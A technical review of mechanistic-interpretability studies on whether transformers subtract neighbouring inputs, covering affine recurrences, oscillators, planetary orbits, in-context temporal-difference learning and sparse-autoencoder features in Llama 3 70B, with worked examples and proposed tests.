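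| The component carries | Output taken from 27 34 41 | Output taken from 58 65 72 |
|---|---|---|
| The last number | 41 + 3 = 44 | 72 + 3 = 75 |
| The previous number | 41 + (41 − 34) = 48 | 41 + (41 − 65) = 17 |
| The step | 41 + 7 = 48 | 41 + 7 = 48 |

The first row assumes that the model has already computed the step of +3 elsewhere. The first swap keeps the last number the same, so it would detect components that carry information about the step, but it can't distinguish the step from a copy of the previous number. The second swap can separate them, because the two series share no numbers in their last two positions. A label such as "counting in sevens" would also give 48 in both columns, so the test should include steps that few texts count in, such as 17 and 23.

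Hu and colleagues have already done something similar with number pairs such as 12→19. They averaged the outputs of the three main heads over many prompts with the same difference, then added these averages to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, such as "41→". They also added the average outputs of 30 other heads, which carried no information about the difference. The model gave the right answer 79% of the time, compared with 87% when the prompt included examples.

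The same procedure would work for counting series, because averaging removes the differences between individual numbers and keeps the step. A researcher could average each head's output at the last number over many series that count up by 7, add the result to the model's activations on a prompt containing only 41, and check whether the model continues with 48.

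## A three-layer transformer trained on affine recurrences

A pretrained language model can continue many counting series from memory. It could not do this for sequences of random vectors, so small models trained on such sequences give a cleaner test of differencing. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences that follow an affine recurrence:

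a_n = c·a_(n−1) + d

Each a_n is a vector of 40 numbers. The multiplier c is a single number, and the offset d is a vector of 40 numbers, like a_n. Both c and d stay fixed within a sequence and change between sequences, and neither is given to the model. The model receives one vector per position, so neighbouring items are at adjacent positions with no commas between them.

Bhargav and Gu drew c and the entries of d and a₀ at random from −2 to 2, then rescaled each sequence so that its longest vector had a length between 1 and 2. After 100,000 training steps, the model's mean squared error was 0.0001. If that is averaged over individual vector entries, the typical error is 0.01, compared with a typical entry size of about 0.24 in a vector of length 1.5, so the model was accurate at least on the longer vectors.

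### Why differencing is the natural solution

Subtracting the equation for a_n from the equation for a_(n+1) removes d:

a_(n+1) − a_n = c·(a_n − a_(n−1))

Each step is c times the step before it, so the ratio of two successive steps gives c. Adding the next step to the last vector gives the prediction:

a_(n+1) = a_n + c·(a_n − a_(n−1)) = (1 + c)·a_n − c·a_(n−1)

Suppose one entry of the vector runs 2, 4, 5. The steps are +2 and +1, so c is their ratio, 0.5, and the next number is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 5.5. Using the hidden offset, 3, gives the same result, 0.5 × 5 + 3 = 5.5. Finding c takes at least three vectors, because two give only one step. Bhargav and Gu therefore trained the model only on predictions from the fourth vector on.

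The last two vectors are not enough to make the prediction. The series 6, 4, 5 also ends in 4, 5, but its steps are −2 and +1, so c is −0.5 and the next number is 4.5. The right weights for the last two vectors depend on c:

| c | Weight on a_n | Weight on a_(n−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

When c is between −1 and 0, both weights are positive and sum to one, so the next vector is a weighted average of the last two. A single attention head can compute this without subtracting. The other cases need weights of opposite sign. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* that one attention head alone could not produce such weights but two could. Bhargav and Gu's model has eight heads in each layer.

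The model does not have to subtract neighbours, however. Subtracting the equation for any earlier vector also removes d. Using the first one gives

a_(n+1) = a₁ + c·(a_n − a₀)

### The first layer adds the previous vector

Seven of the eight heads in the first layer attend to the previous vector, as a differencing circuit would require. To find out what they write, Bhargav and Gu applied the layer's OV matrices to vectors from the residual stream and plotted each entry of the result against the same entry of the input. The points lay close to a line through zero, with an R² of 0.83 and a slope between 2.1 and 2.5. The layer therefore computes roughly

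a_n + α·a_(n−1), with α between 2.1 and 2.5

This is a sum, whereas differencing would subtract one vector from the other. With α = 2.3, adding 1 to every entry of both vectors raises every entry of the result by 3.3, but would leave a difference unchanged. The sum also differs from the exact formula, in which the weight on a_(n−1) varies with c and never exceeds 2. The sequences 2, 4, 5 and 6, 4, 5 both give 5 + 2.3 × 4 = 14.2, so the information that separates their next terms, 5.5 and 4.5, must come from somewhere else.

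Bhargav and Gu suggest that the sum is a crude first estimate of the next vector. Replacing a_n with c·a_(n−1) + d turns the sum into (c + α)·a_(n−1) + d. Because α is greater than 2 and c is greater than −2, c + α is always positive. When c is negative, the sequence oscillates and a_(n+1) tends to resemble a_(n−1), so the sum has roughly the right shape. The weights 1 and 2.3 are in the right proportion only when c is about −0.7, and even then the estimate is 3.3 times too large.

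### The last layer subtracts similar vectors

Bhargav and Gu measured each head's direct effect on the prediction by translating the head's output into the model's 40 output numbers and taking the dot product with the correct next vector. The first-layer heads pushed the prediction towards the correct vector, the middle-layer heads had almost no direct effect, and the last-layer heads pushed it away.

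The last-layer heads work in three steps:

1. The QK matrix is close to the identity, so the attention score between two positions is roughly the dot product of their residual stream vectors. Similar vectors get high scores and opposite vectors get negative ones.
2. Normalising the scores leaves opposite vectors with an attention weight near zero.
3. The OV matrix is close to the negative of the identity, so the head writes the negative of the weighted average.

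In an idealised example, five stream vectors alternate as v, −v, v, −v, v, and QK is exactly the identity. Layer normalisation gives each vector a length of √128 because the stream has 128 dimensions. The dot product of two equal vectors is then 128, which the model divides by 8 to get a score of 16. Opposite vectors score −16. At the fifth position, the head gives a third of its attention to each of the first, third and fifth vectors and almost none to the other two, then writes −v. At the fourth position, it attends to the second and fourth. The attention weights look like a checkerboard when plotted for all positions.

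Bhargav and Gu found this pattern when c was negative. The recurrence has a fixed point, d/(1 − c), and each vector's offset from it is c times the previous vector's. When c is negative, successive vectors fall on opposite sides of the fixed point, so the similar ones are two positions apart. The checkerboard disappears if c is positive, because all the vectors stay on the same side.

The last layer's subtraction therefore does not compare neighbours. In an alternating sequence, the heads mostly skip the previous position. They are more like the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues analysed in GPT-2 small, which also attends to content that matches the current prediction and writes its negative.

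Bhargav and Gu tested the first step by replacing the QK matrices of five last-layer heads. Each replacement acted as the identity on a random 64 of the stream's 128 dimensions and discarded the rest. The error stayed at 0.0001, so it doesn't depend on the exact matrices these heads learned. Making the same heads attend equally to all positions would be a useful control. If the error still didn't change, the model would not depend on their attention pattern.

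In Bhargav and Gu's account, the first layer overestimates the next vector and the last layer corrects it. This account does not fit sequences that alternate in sign and grow in magnitude. With c = −1.5 and d = 0, the series 2, −3, 4.5 continues with −6.75, but the first layer's sum is 4.5 − 2.3 × 3 = −2.4. That estimate is already too small in magnitude, and subtracting similar vectors would shrink it further.

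The final normalisation makes the size of the predicted vector harder to trace, because shrinking the whole stream vector does not change the output. To predict a smaller vector, the model has to put a larger share of the stream vector's length into directions that the output layer discards.

### Where the model could get c

The model must find c to be this accurate, but neither the first layer's sum nor the last layer's negative copies explain how it does so. The middle layer would be a natural place to compute c. Most of that layer's heads attend to the second vector, a₁, where the first layer has already added information about a₀. The first difference, a₁ − a₀, could therefore be available there.

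But these heads seem to matter little. When Bhargav and Gu replaced the heads' outputs with averages over 1,000 samples, the error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Both figures are rounded, so the error could have barely changed or grown almost fivefold. Even a fivefold increase would leave the error small, so the model must get most of its information about c in another way.

The MLPs are a plausible alternative. Each has 3,072 neurons, which is 24 times the width of the residual stream, compared with the usual four times. The MLPs also have about three times as many weights as the attention heads. Bhargav and Gu measured only the MLPs' direct effect on the output, which was mainly in the correct direction at the last few positions, but did not test whether an MLP subtracts one vector from another.

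A positive weight on the previous vector would fit the hand-built circuit with a copying head and a subtracting MLP only if the first layer also stored a_(n−1) separately from the sum.

### Information outside the embedding space

The residual stream has room for a separate copy of a_(n−1), because the 40 input numbers enter through 40 of its 128 dimensions, leaving 88 free. Bhargav and Gu calculated that 84.15% of the first-layer heads' output, measured by length, lies outside the 40-dimensional embedding space. If that part includes a copy of a_(n−1), the first MLP could separate it from the current term and compute their difference.

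Models trained on a closely related task do store such a copy. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used sequences in which a hidden matrix W turns each vector into the next, with no offset. After training, a linear probe could read the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. They propose that later layers use these pairs of current and previous vectors to fit W by gradient descent, starting from a guess Φ and reducing the errors s_t − Φ·s_(t−1), where s_t is the vector at position t. If Φ is the identity, each error is a first difference. Otherwise, it is the difference between a vector and a prediction made from the previous vector. A similar fit could handle an affine recurrence by estimating c and d together, without first removing d.

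The 84% figure is weak evidence for a hidden copy, though. A random direction in the stream would have about 83% of its length outside the embedding space (√(88/128)), so the heads don't seem to favour the free dimensions.

It is also hard to reconcile with the linear fit. An R² of 0.83 leaves about 41% of the output's length unexplained (√0.17). If the vectors the heads read lay inside the embedding space, at most that 41% could fall outside it. Both figures can be right only if much of the input was already outside that space, perhaps because of the position embeddings. In that case, the slope of 2.1–2.5 partly reflects how the heads copy position information and is weaker evidence of what they do with the sequence itself.

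These results all come from one trained model. Bhargav and Gu did not remove any of the first-layer heads, so the evidence for the sum comes only from the heads' weights and attention patterns.

### Recovering the formula from changed inputs

A transformer trained on another recurrence can avoid differencing altogether. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on affine recurrences of whole numbers that keep only the remainder after division by a modulus m. Subtracting neighbours would remove the hidden offset here too. With m = 2048, a model with one layer and one head instead looked back by the largest power of two that the context allowed (2, 4, 8 or more positions). At a distance of 2^k, the last k binary digits repeat, so the model could copy them. When Tao and colleagues blocked attention to everything except the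 most attended position, the model could still copy these digits but could no longer predict the higher ones. Bhargav and Gu's sequences have no modulus, so this shortcut would not work on them.

Even when a model predicts correctly, different formulas can give the same answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, give the example of a series in which each number is the sum of the previous three, modulo 127. Subtracting the same equation one position earlier gives a shorter rule:

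q_t = 2q_(t−1) − q_(t−4)

Models readily learned shortcuts of this kind when the shortcuts could be used early in the sequence. To tell which formula a model used, Chen and colleagues gave it random numbers that followed no recurrence and fitted coefficients to its predictions. Attention maps were not enough to identify the formula, because models also attended to earlier numbers they didn't need.

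Bhargav and Gu's model has to infer c from the sequence, so completely random vectors would not work, but a researcher could add a small vector ε to a single input. All the vectors in a sequence lie on a straight line, because every step is a multiple of the first. If ε is perpendicular to that line, the steps along it stay the same, so a method that estimates c from them should still give the same value.

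The table shows how much the prediction should move for a sequence of eleven vectors with c = 0.5:

| Method | ε added to the last vector | ε added to the one before it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting neighbours | 1.5ε | −0.5ε |
| Comparing with the first two vectors | 0.5ε | 0 |
| Fitting c and d to the whole sequence | 0.6ε | 0.05ε |

Only the first method gives the previous vector a negative weight. A clear shift of −0.5ε would therefore be good evidence that the model subtracts neighbours, despite the positive weight in its first layer.

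## Transformers trained on oscillators and orbits

If a model receives an object's position r at regular intervals Δt, the difference between consecutive positions, divided by Δt, approximates the velocity v. The change in that difference from one interval to the next, called the second difference, approximates the acceleration a when divided by Δt².

To get a formula for the next position, expand the next and previous positions around the current one:

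r(t + Δt) = r(t) + v·Δt + ½a·Δt² + …

r(t − Δt) = r(t) − v·Δt + ½a·Δt² − …

Adding the two lines cancels the velocity:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

The part 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) continues the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the acceleration bends the path. Take a planet that circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration is −r/|r|³. With Δt = 0.2, it moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0), and the next position follows:

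| Quantity | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) | 1.0199 | 0.1987 |
| Acceleration term, a·Δt² | −0.0400 | 0 |
| Predicted position | 0.9799 | 0.1987 |
| True position | 0.9801 | 0.1987 |

Computing the straight line requires both positions, but the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position. A model can therefore compute the force of gravity without subtracting one position from another.

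### Oscillators with velocity as an input

A mass on a frictionless spring has acceleration −ω²x, where x is its position and ω sets how fast it oscillates. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers to predict this motion, each with one to five layers and one attention head per layer. The models received both position and velocity at each step, so they didn't need to subtract positions to find the velocity. They had to infer the effect of ω and the time step Δt, which varied between series and were not in the input.

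The study compared three numerical methods that the models might use. Each treats position and velocity together as a state s, whose rate of change is a matrix A multiplied by s.

| Method | Next state | Quantity the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Weighted sum of several past states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | s + AΔt·s + (AΔt)²·s/2 + … | Powers of AΔt |
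| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt)·s | e^(AΔt) |

The matrix exponential is exact for any Δt and uses only the current state. Without friction, the next position is cos(ωΔt)·x + sin(ωΔt)/ω·v. For ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5, a mass at rest at position 1 moves to 0.878.

Kantamneni and colleagues set four criteria for showing that a model uses a method:

1. A probe can read the method's quantity from the hidden states.
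2. Models that encode the quantity better also predict better.
3. The quantity explains almost all the variance in some hidden state.
4. Changing the quantity in the hidden state changes the prediction as the method requires.

They count criteria 1 and 2 as correlational evidence, criterion 3 as weak causal evidence and criterion 4 as strong causal evidence. The matrix exponential scored highest on all four:

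| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the intervention, the team calculated a hidden state from each method's quantity alone and inserted it into the model. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still predicted better than guessing the average. When the team changed Δt in the calculation, the predictions followed the new value best with the matrix exponential. The other two methods' scores may be by-products of the matrix exponential, because artificial hidden states built only from e^(AΔt) gave them similar scores on criteria 1 and 3.

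A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. When the team first tried the criteria on the simpler task y = wx, changing w worked fully in only 4 of 25 models. A model may also solve the task without computing the expected quantity. It can predict y₂ as (x₂/x₁)·y₁ without computing w, just as it can compute 2x_t − x_(t−1) without computing the step.

The training data also favoured the matrix exponential, because the interval Δt could be as long as a full oscillation and the other two methods are accurate only for short intervals. In a second experiment, with friction and intervals of at most a thirteenth of an oscillation, the multistep method scored almost as well on the probes as the matrix exponential (0.51 against 0.54). But all three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states, so these models may use another method.

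One exact method that was not on the list uses two past positions:

x_(t+1) = 2cos(ωΔt)·x_t − x_(t−1)

For short intervals, 2cos(ωΔt) is close to 2 − ω²Δt², which gives the second-difference formula with a = −ω²x. The same rule predicts the velocity from the last two velocities. The only number it needs is cos(ωΔt), which is an entry of e^(AΔt), so a hidden state that encodes the matrix exponential also encodes this number. The scores are therefore evidence against the standard multistep method, but not against every method that uses past positions.

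Changing one input at a time would distinguish the two-position rule from the matrix exponential. Raising only the previous position by a small amount would lower the position predicted by the two-position rule by the same amount. It would not change the matrix exponential's prediction, as long as the model's estimate of the matrix stayed the same. Raising only the current velocity should change the position predicted by the matrix exponential but not the one predicted by the two-position rule.

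The study also leaves open how the models infer the matrix. They have to relate each state to the one before it, but they could do so without subtracting one from the other. For example, they could fit a matrix to many pairs of consecutive states, as von Oswald and colleagues propose for a similar task.

### Weights on past positions

A model that receives only positions has to get the velocity from the past. Duthé and colleagues studied this case with a mass on a spring with slight friction, measured 25 times a second. The next position is again a weighted sum of the last two:

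x_(t+1) = a₁x_t + a₂x_(t−1)

They describe an attention head as a filter that gives each lag, or number of steps back, its own weight. A lag's weight is its attention times an output weight w shared by all lags. Attention is never negative, so every lag's weight has the same sign as w.

| Spring | a₁ | a₂ | Result with one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff (2,000 N/m) | −0.44 | −0.98 | Reproduced the oscillation |
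| Soft (500 N/m) | about +1.2 | −0.98 | Too smooth, with no peak at the correct frequency |

The stiff spring doesn't need a subtraction because the mass completes more than a quarter of an oscillation between measurements, which makes cos(ωΔt) negative. If Duthé and colleagues had measured the same spring 50 times a second, a₁ would have been positive and the single head would have failed. The sampling rate, as well as the physics, can therefore determine whether a model needs to subtract neighbours.

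The failure also depends on Duthé and colleagues having switched off the residual connection to isolate attention. That connection keeps the current position in the stream, and the hand-built circuit with one subtracting head relies on it.

With two heads and still no residual connection, the model reproduced the soft spring's motion. The heads' learned output weights were 1.087 and −1.244, so they have opposite signs, as in a difference, and are nearly equal in size. If the attention stayed fixed, adding 1 to both positions would change the output by only 1.087 − 1.244 = −0.157, while an exact difference would not change.

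But these two weights can't give the correct formula with fixed attention. The soft spring's coefficients add up to about +0.26, not −0.157, so the heads must also shift their attention as the positions change. We can't tell from the signs which position the model subtracts from which without knowing the attention weights.

A single head can even produce opposite signs by shifting its attention. In the blog post *Physics 1* (2026), Liu trained a one-head model without an MLP on motion at constant speed, where x₂ = 2x₁ − x₀. The model adds a position embedding to each input, p₀ or p₁, and computes

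W·(α₀(x₀ + p₀) + α₁(x₁ + p₁))

where α₀ and α₁ are the attention weights and W is an output weight. In the trained model, α₁ was close to 0.300 + 0.068x₁ − 0.006x₀. A larger x₁ therefore moves attention from p₀ to p₁, which changes the output in proportion to p₁ − p₀. If p₁ is far enough below p₀, this effect is larger than the direct contribution of x₁ and has the opposite sign.

The result is approximately 0.171x₁ − 0.088x₀. The ratio of the two weights is −1.94, close to the correct −2, but the model also has small quadratic terms and a mean squared error of about 0.001. Training succeeded only from some random starting points. The model learned to subtract without a separate head for each sign, a design that the table of differencing circuits did not include.

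Liu concludes that a one-layer transformer cannot represent this motion exactly and suspects that deeper ones also only approximate it. But the formula above has no residual connection. With one, a head that attends only to x₀ and writes −½x₀ leaves x₁ − ½x₀ in the stream, and an output weight of 2 scales this to the exact answer, 2x₁ − x₀.

Duthé and colleagues also tested a transformer with an MLP on the Van der Pol oscillator, whose friction depends on its position. The model received the last five positions and no velocities. Without position embeddings, the head averaged the five positions almost evenly, which seems to discard their order. But the current position also reaches the MLP separately, and comparing it with the average shows which way the mass is moving:

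| Last five positions | Average | Current position minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 1.8, 1.7, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

In both rows the difference is twice the latest step. An MLP that received only the current position had a mean squared error of 0.025, because both rows gave it the same input. Adding attention without position embeddings reduced the error to 0.0018. With position embeddings, the head could weight each lag differently, and the best type of model reached an error of 0.00002. The attention patterns are consistent with a filter that estimates velocity, but they don't show the sign of each lag's contribution, which also depends on the value weights and the MLP.

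### Orbits, forces and ellipses

A transformer can predict orbits accurately without a model of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed depending on which part of the data they examined.

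*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the input. The earlier model divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 Earth–sun distances, into 7,000 tokens. The token vectors started random, so the model had to learn which tokens stood for nearby values. After training, a linear readout of the coordinate from these vectors had an R² of 0.86. For evenly spaced tokens, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 Earth–sun distances, or twice Jupiter's distance from the sun. Subtracting two such readouts would not give a usable step, though later layers could recover the positions nonlinearly.

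Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They simulated elliptical orbits with Δt = 0.2 and the same law of gravity as in the worked example. After 50 true positions, a model had to generate the next 50 from its own predictions. The first models drifted badly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu (2026), in *Physics 2*, reports that a transformer similarly followed circular motion at first but then departed from it.

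Errors of this kind grow quickly in any model that relies on the last two positions, because an error in a position also causes an error in the velocity. For motion in a straight line, a constant error of δ per prediction adds up to n(n + 1)/2·δ after n predictions. An error of 0.001 per prediction therefore adds up to about 1.3 after 50 predictions, which is comparable to the size of the simulated orbits.

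Adding noise to the input positions during training made the models much more stable, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best. Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the models could use and trained linear probes for two kinds of quantity. The table gives the approximate R² from the best layer.

| Probed quantities | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
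| Size and components of the force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with a context of two positions is called Newtonian because it represents forces, and the model with a context of 100 positions is called Keplerian after Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. The scores changed steadily across the context lengths in between.

Their reason for choosing two positions is the formula at the start of this section, in which the next position depends only on the last two and the force. With a long context, the model can fit the whole ellipse instead. An orbit with the sun at the origin satisfies

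|r| + e_x·x + e_y·y = p

where e_x, e_y and p are constants. For example, the orbit with e_x = 0.5, e_y = 0 and p = 1 passes through (0.67, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Any three positions on an orbit are enough to find its constants, in whatever order they come. The size of the ellipse then determines how fast the planet moves at each point. A Keplerian model therefore has no need to subtract neighbouring positions.

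Using many positions also helps a model when the measurements are noisy. On a circular orbit at a distance of 1, the planet moves about 0.2 between measurements. With noise of 0.1 on every coordinate, each component of the measured step has an error of about 0.14. A long context lets the model average out much of this noise, and the models with longer contexts predicted more accurately.

The Newtonian model looks like a better place to find a differencing circuit, but Liu and colleagues did not identify any component that subtracts positions. They probed for the force, the position and various powers of the distance to the sun, but not for the velocity or the step. Since the force depends only on the current position, even a force probe with an R² of 0.999 can't show that the model compared that position with the previous one. The probes also don't show that the model uses the force to make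 its prediction. A comparison with an untrained network would also help, since Darade and Thorat found that some quantities are highly decodable before training.

The model's accuracy is better evidence of subtraction than its force probes are. The model receives only two positions, so to predict as well as the formula, it has to give the earlier position a weight of about −1. The study does not show where in the model this negative weight arises.

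To find a component that encodes the step between a planet's previous and current positions, researchers would need pairs of orbits that pass through the same point at different velocities. The force is the same for both planets at that point, so a component that encodes only the force should give the same output for both, while one that encodes the step should give different outputs. If the component encodes the step and not the previous position, its output should also stay the same when a researcher shifts both positions by the same amount.

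*Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu's commentary on the orbit study, suggests building transformers in which some heads attend only to nearby positions, so that they can construct derivatives, while others keep the full context. Language models already learn previous-token heads without this restriction. It would be worth checking whether the Keplerian model has such a head, because its force score of 0.9 doesn't rule out that it also computes steps.

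### Forecasting from counted transitions

A transformer can also use neighbouring values without subtracting them. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on a single variable from one simulated system, then tested them on a different system. They considered whether a model might forecast the new system by approximating time derivatives, which would involve differences, or by estimating a transfer operator, which describes how often each recent history leads to each next value.

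The results favoured the transfer operator. The team used the models' forecasts to reconstruct the transition probabilities between short histories, and the main patterns decayed at nearly the same rates as in the real system. The error in the long-run distribution of values also fell roughly in inverse proportion to the context length, as expected if the models count transitions. The models seemed to use longer histories for more complex systems, in proportion to the system's dimension.

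Suppose the model divides the values into numbered bins and the latest value is in bin 14. The series is rising if the previous value was in bin 13 and falling if it was in bin 15. A model can learn what usually follows each pair of bins by joining the two bin numbers, without computing the difference of +1 or −1.

Counting transitions and continuing the step would give different predictions for values that the context has not covered. If a series has moved through bins 13, 14 and 15 but never near 53, a model that only counts transitions has no basis for predicting what follows 53, 54. A model that continues the step would predict 55. This test works only for systems whose rule of motion is the same in both ranges of values, such as motion at constant speed. The published evidence comes from the models' forecasts and overall attention patterns, so it does not rule out a component that computes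 steps alongside the counting.

Pretrained language models show a pattern that resembles numerical differencing. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3 models the values of a simulated physical quantity at 14 points in space, written as numbers, at successive time steps. The error in predicting the final step fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of time steps, much like the error of standard solvers that approximate derivatives by differences.

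The total time was fixed, however, so a larger N also meant shorter intervals and smaller changes from one state to the next. The error of a model that only repeated the last state would therefore also fall as 1/N. The team chose series that changed noticeably at each step, so repetition alone would not have predicted them well, but the 1/N trend cannot show that the models compute differences. A head that computed differences would also have to look much further back than the previous token, since the last value at the same point in space is 28 tokens earlier.

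## Temporal-difference errors in trained transformers and Llama

A model that predicts an orbit can find both of the positions it needs to subtract in its input. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions pay off, the most important difference is between two estimates that the learner makes itself. The value V(s) of a state s is the total reward the learner expects from s onwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, usually just below 1. When the learner moves from s to a new state s′ and receives a reward r, the temporal-difference error (TD error) is

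δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error δ is a better-informed estimate from after the move minus the estimate from before it. Temporal-difference learning adds a fraction α of this error to the old estimate, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

Suppose a player expects 5 points at the start of a game, then goes left and finds an apple, which usually leads to 9 points. The move earns no points. With a discount factor γ = 0.99, the TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 5 = 3.91, and with a learning rate α = 0.1, the estimate for the start rises to 5.39. When there is no reward and γ = 1, the TD error is the difference between consecutive value estimates, V(s′) − V(s).

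The states s and s′ are consecutive in time, but not necessarily at adjacent token positions. In a text, one time step can take up a sentence or a paragraph. A researcher can also represent both states at a single position. A transformer can therefore compute TD errors without a circuit that subtracts between adjacent positions.

### Subtracting two states within one position

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a transformer in which each layer performs one round of temporal-difference learning. It uses linear attention, which omits the step that makes attention weights positive and sum to one, so the weights can be negative.

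Each position, or column, of the prompt describes one move. It holds the features φ(s) of the state, the discounted features γφ(s′) of the next state and the reward r. The last column holds only the features of the state whose value the model should estimate. The estimate has the form w·φ(s), where the weights w start at zero. In the simplest version, each layer works as follows:

1. In each column, the QK matrix subtracts one state from the other to get γφ(s′) − φ(s).
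2. The dot product of this difference with the φ(s) of each move in the prompt gives the attention scores.
3. The layer multiplies each move's reward entry by its score, averages the results and adds the average to the column's own reward entry.

The entry that began as r then equals r + γw·φ(s′) − w·φ(s), which is the TD error for the current w. The next layer uses these errors to update w again:

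w ← w + (1/n) Σ δ_k φ(s_k)

where n is the number of moves in the prompt. For example, take one move from A to B with no reward, and another from B to the end of the game with a reward of 1. Each state has its own feature, γ is 0.9 and the model has to estimate the value of A.

| | Entry for A → B | Entry for B → end | Estimated value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |
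| After layer 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

The first layer raises the value of B to 0.5, so the TD error for the move from A to B becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The second layer uses this error to raise the value of A. With more layers, the estimate for A would approach the correct value, 0.9.

This prompt layout needs no previous-token head because both states of a move share one column, so the subtraction happens within a position. Attention between columns brings in what the model has learned about values from the other moves. If each state had its own position, an earlier head would first have to combine neighbouring states in one position, as in the models that von Oswald and colleagues trained on sequences of vectors.

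To compute the TD error, the model must estimate the values of the two states, not just subtract one state from the other. Wang and colleagues show that a linear recurrent network can't compute the TD error even when given the same columns. It can only add up weighted inputs, but the TD error requires multiplying the contents of one column by those of another.

### What the model learned in training

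Wang and colleagues then trained a model with three layers that shared the same weights, starting from random values. The 4,000 training tasks had ten states each, with random rewards, features and transition probabilities, and each prompt showed 30 moves. Training also used TD errors, but calculated them from the model's outputs. It pushed the model towards accurate values without specifying how to compute them.

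Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the construction. The part of the QK matrix that reads the current state approached −I, the part that reads the next state approached +I, and the other entries stayed near zero. The comparison ignores the overall scale of the weights, which only changes the size of each update. The same pattern appeared, with some noise, on tasks based on CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. It did not appear when every task used the same features or the same transition probabilities.

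One-layer models learned a version without the subtraction. Their only layer starts with w = 0, so all value estimates are zero and each TD error equals the reward. In three-layer models with separate weights for each layer, the part that reads the next state also weakened in the deeper layers. It is useless in the last layer because the output comes from the final column, which contains no next state. Training therefore seems to produce the subtraction mainly where later layers use it.

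The evidence for ordinary softmax attention is weaker, because Wang and colleagues compared what those models computed but not their weights. The models' value estimates were close to those of temporal-difference learning, but the estimates responded differently to small changes in the final state's features unless the task's true value was a linear function of the features.

Later theoretical work covers more realistic models. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) constructs a two-head softmax transformer that performs a weighted form of the TD update. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extends the theory from estimating values to improving the choice of actions. But the problem of pairing neighbouring states remains. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *One for All* (2026), which covers another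 nonlinear transformer, both still put the two states in one column.

A transformer trained on reinforcement learning tasks may also learn a method other than temporal-difference learning. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained one on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. The model stored intermediate results at earlier tokens and retrieved them when it had to make a decision. Its strategies matched neither the standard algorithms that learn values directly nor those that plan with a model of the environment.

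### Features that follow TD errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, an 80-layer language model, while it worked on three tasks described in text:

- In a two-step game, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose again to receive points. It played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes.
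- In a grid world, Llama read the histories of 50 simulated agents and predicted their next moves. Each move cost an agent one point, except that reaching the goal earned one.
- In a graph walk, Llama read a random walk through 15 words and predicted the next one. The words formed three groups of five, and each word had four neighbours. There were no rewards.

Llama did much better than chance in the game, while the 8B version did not. The team modeled Llama's choices with Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates a value for each action in each state. Q-learning fitted the choices better than a learner that considered only immediate rewards (2,729 against 2,864, where lower is better). A model that only repeated frequent choices scored 5,745.

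The team then trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer and task, and compared each one's features with the TD errors of a learning program that received the same history. For the graph walk, the program learned to predict how often each word would appear later instead of how much reward would follow.

| | Two-step game | Grid world | Graph walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token where the team read the activations | "pick" | "go" | Comma |
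| Distance between successive readings | About 9 tokens | Nearly 20 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Correlation with TD errors | 0.58 | At least 0.75 | Up to 0.60 |
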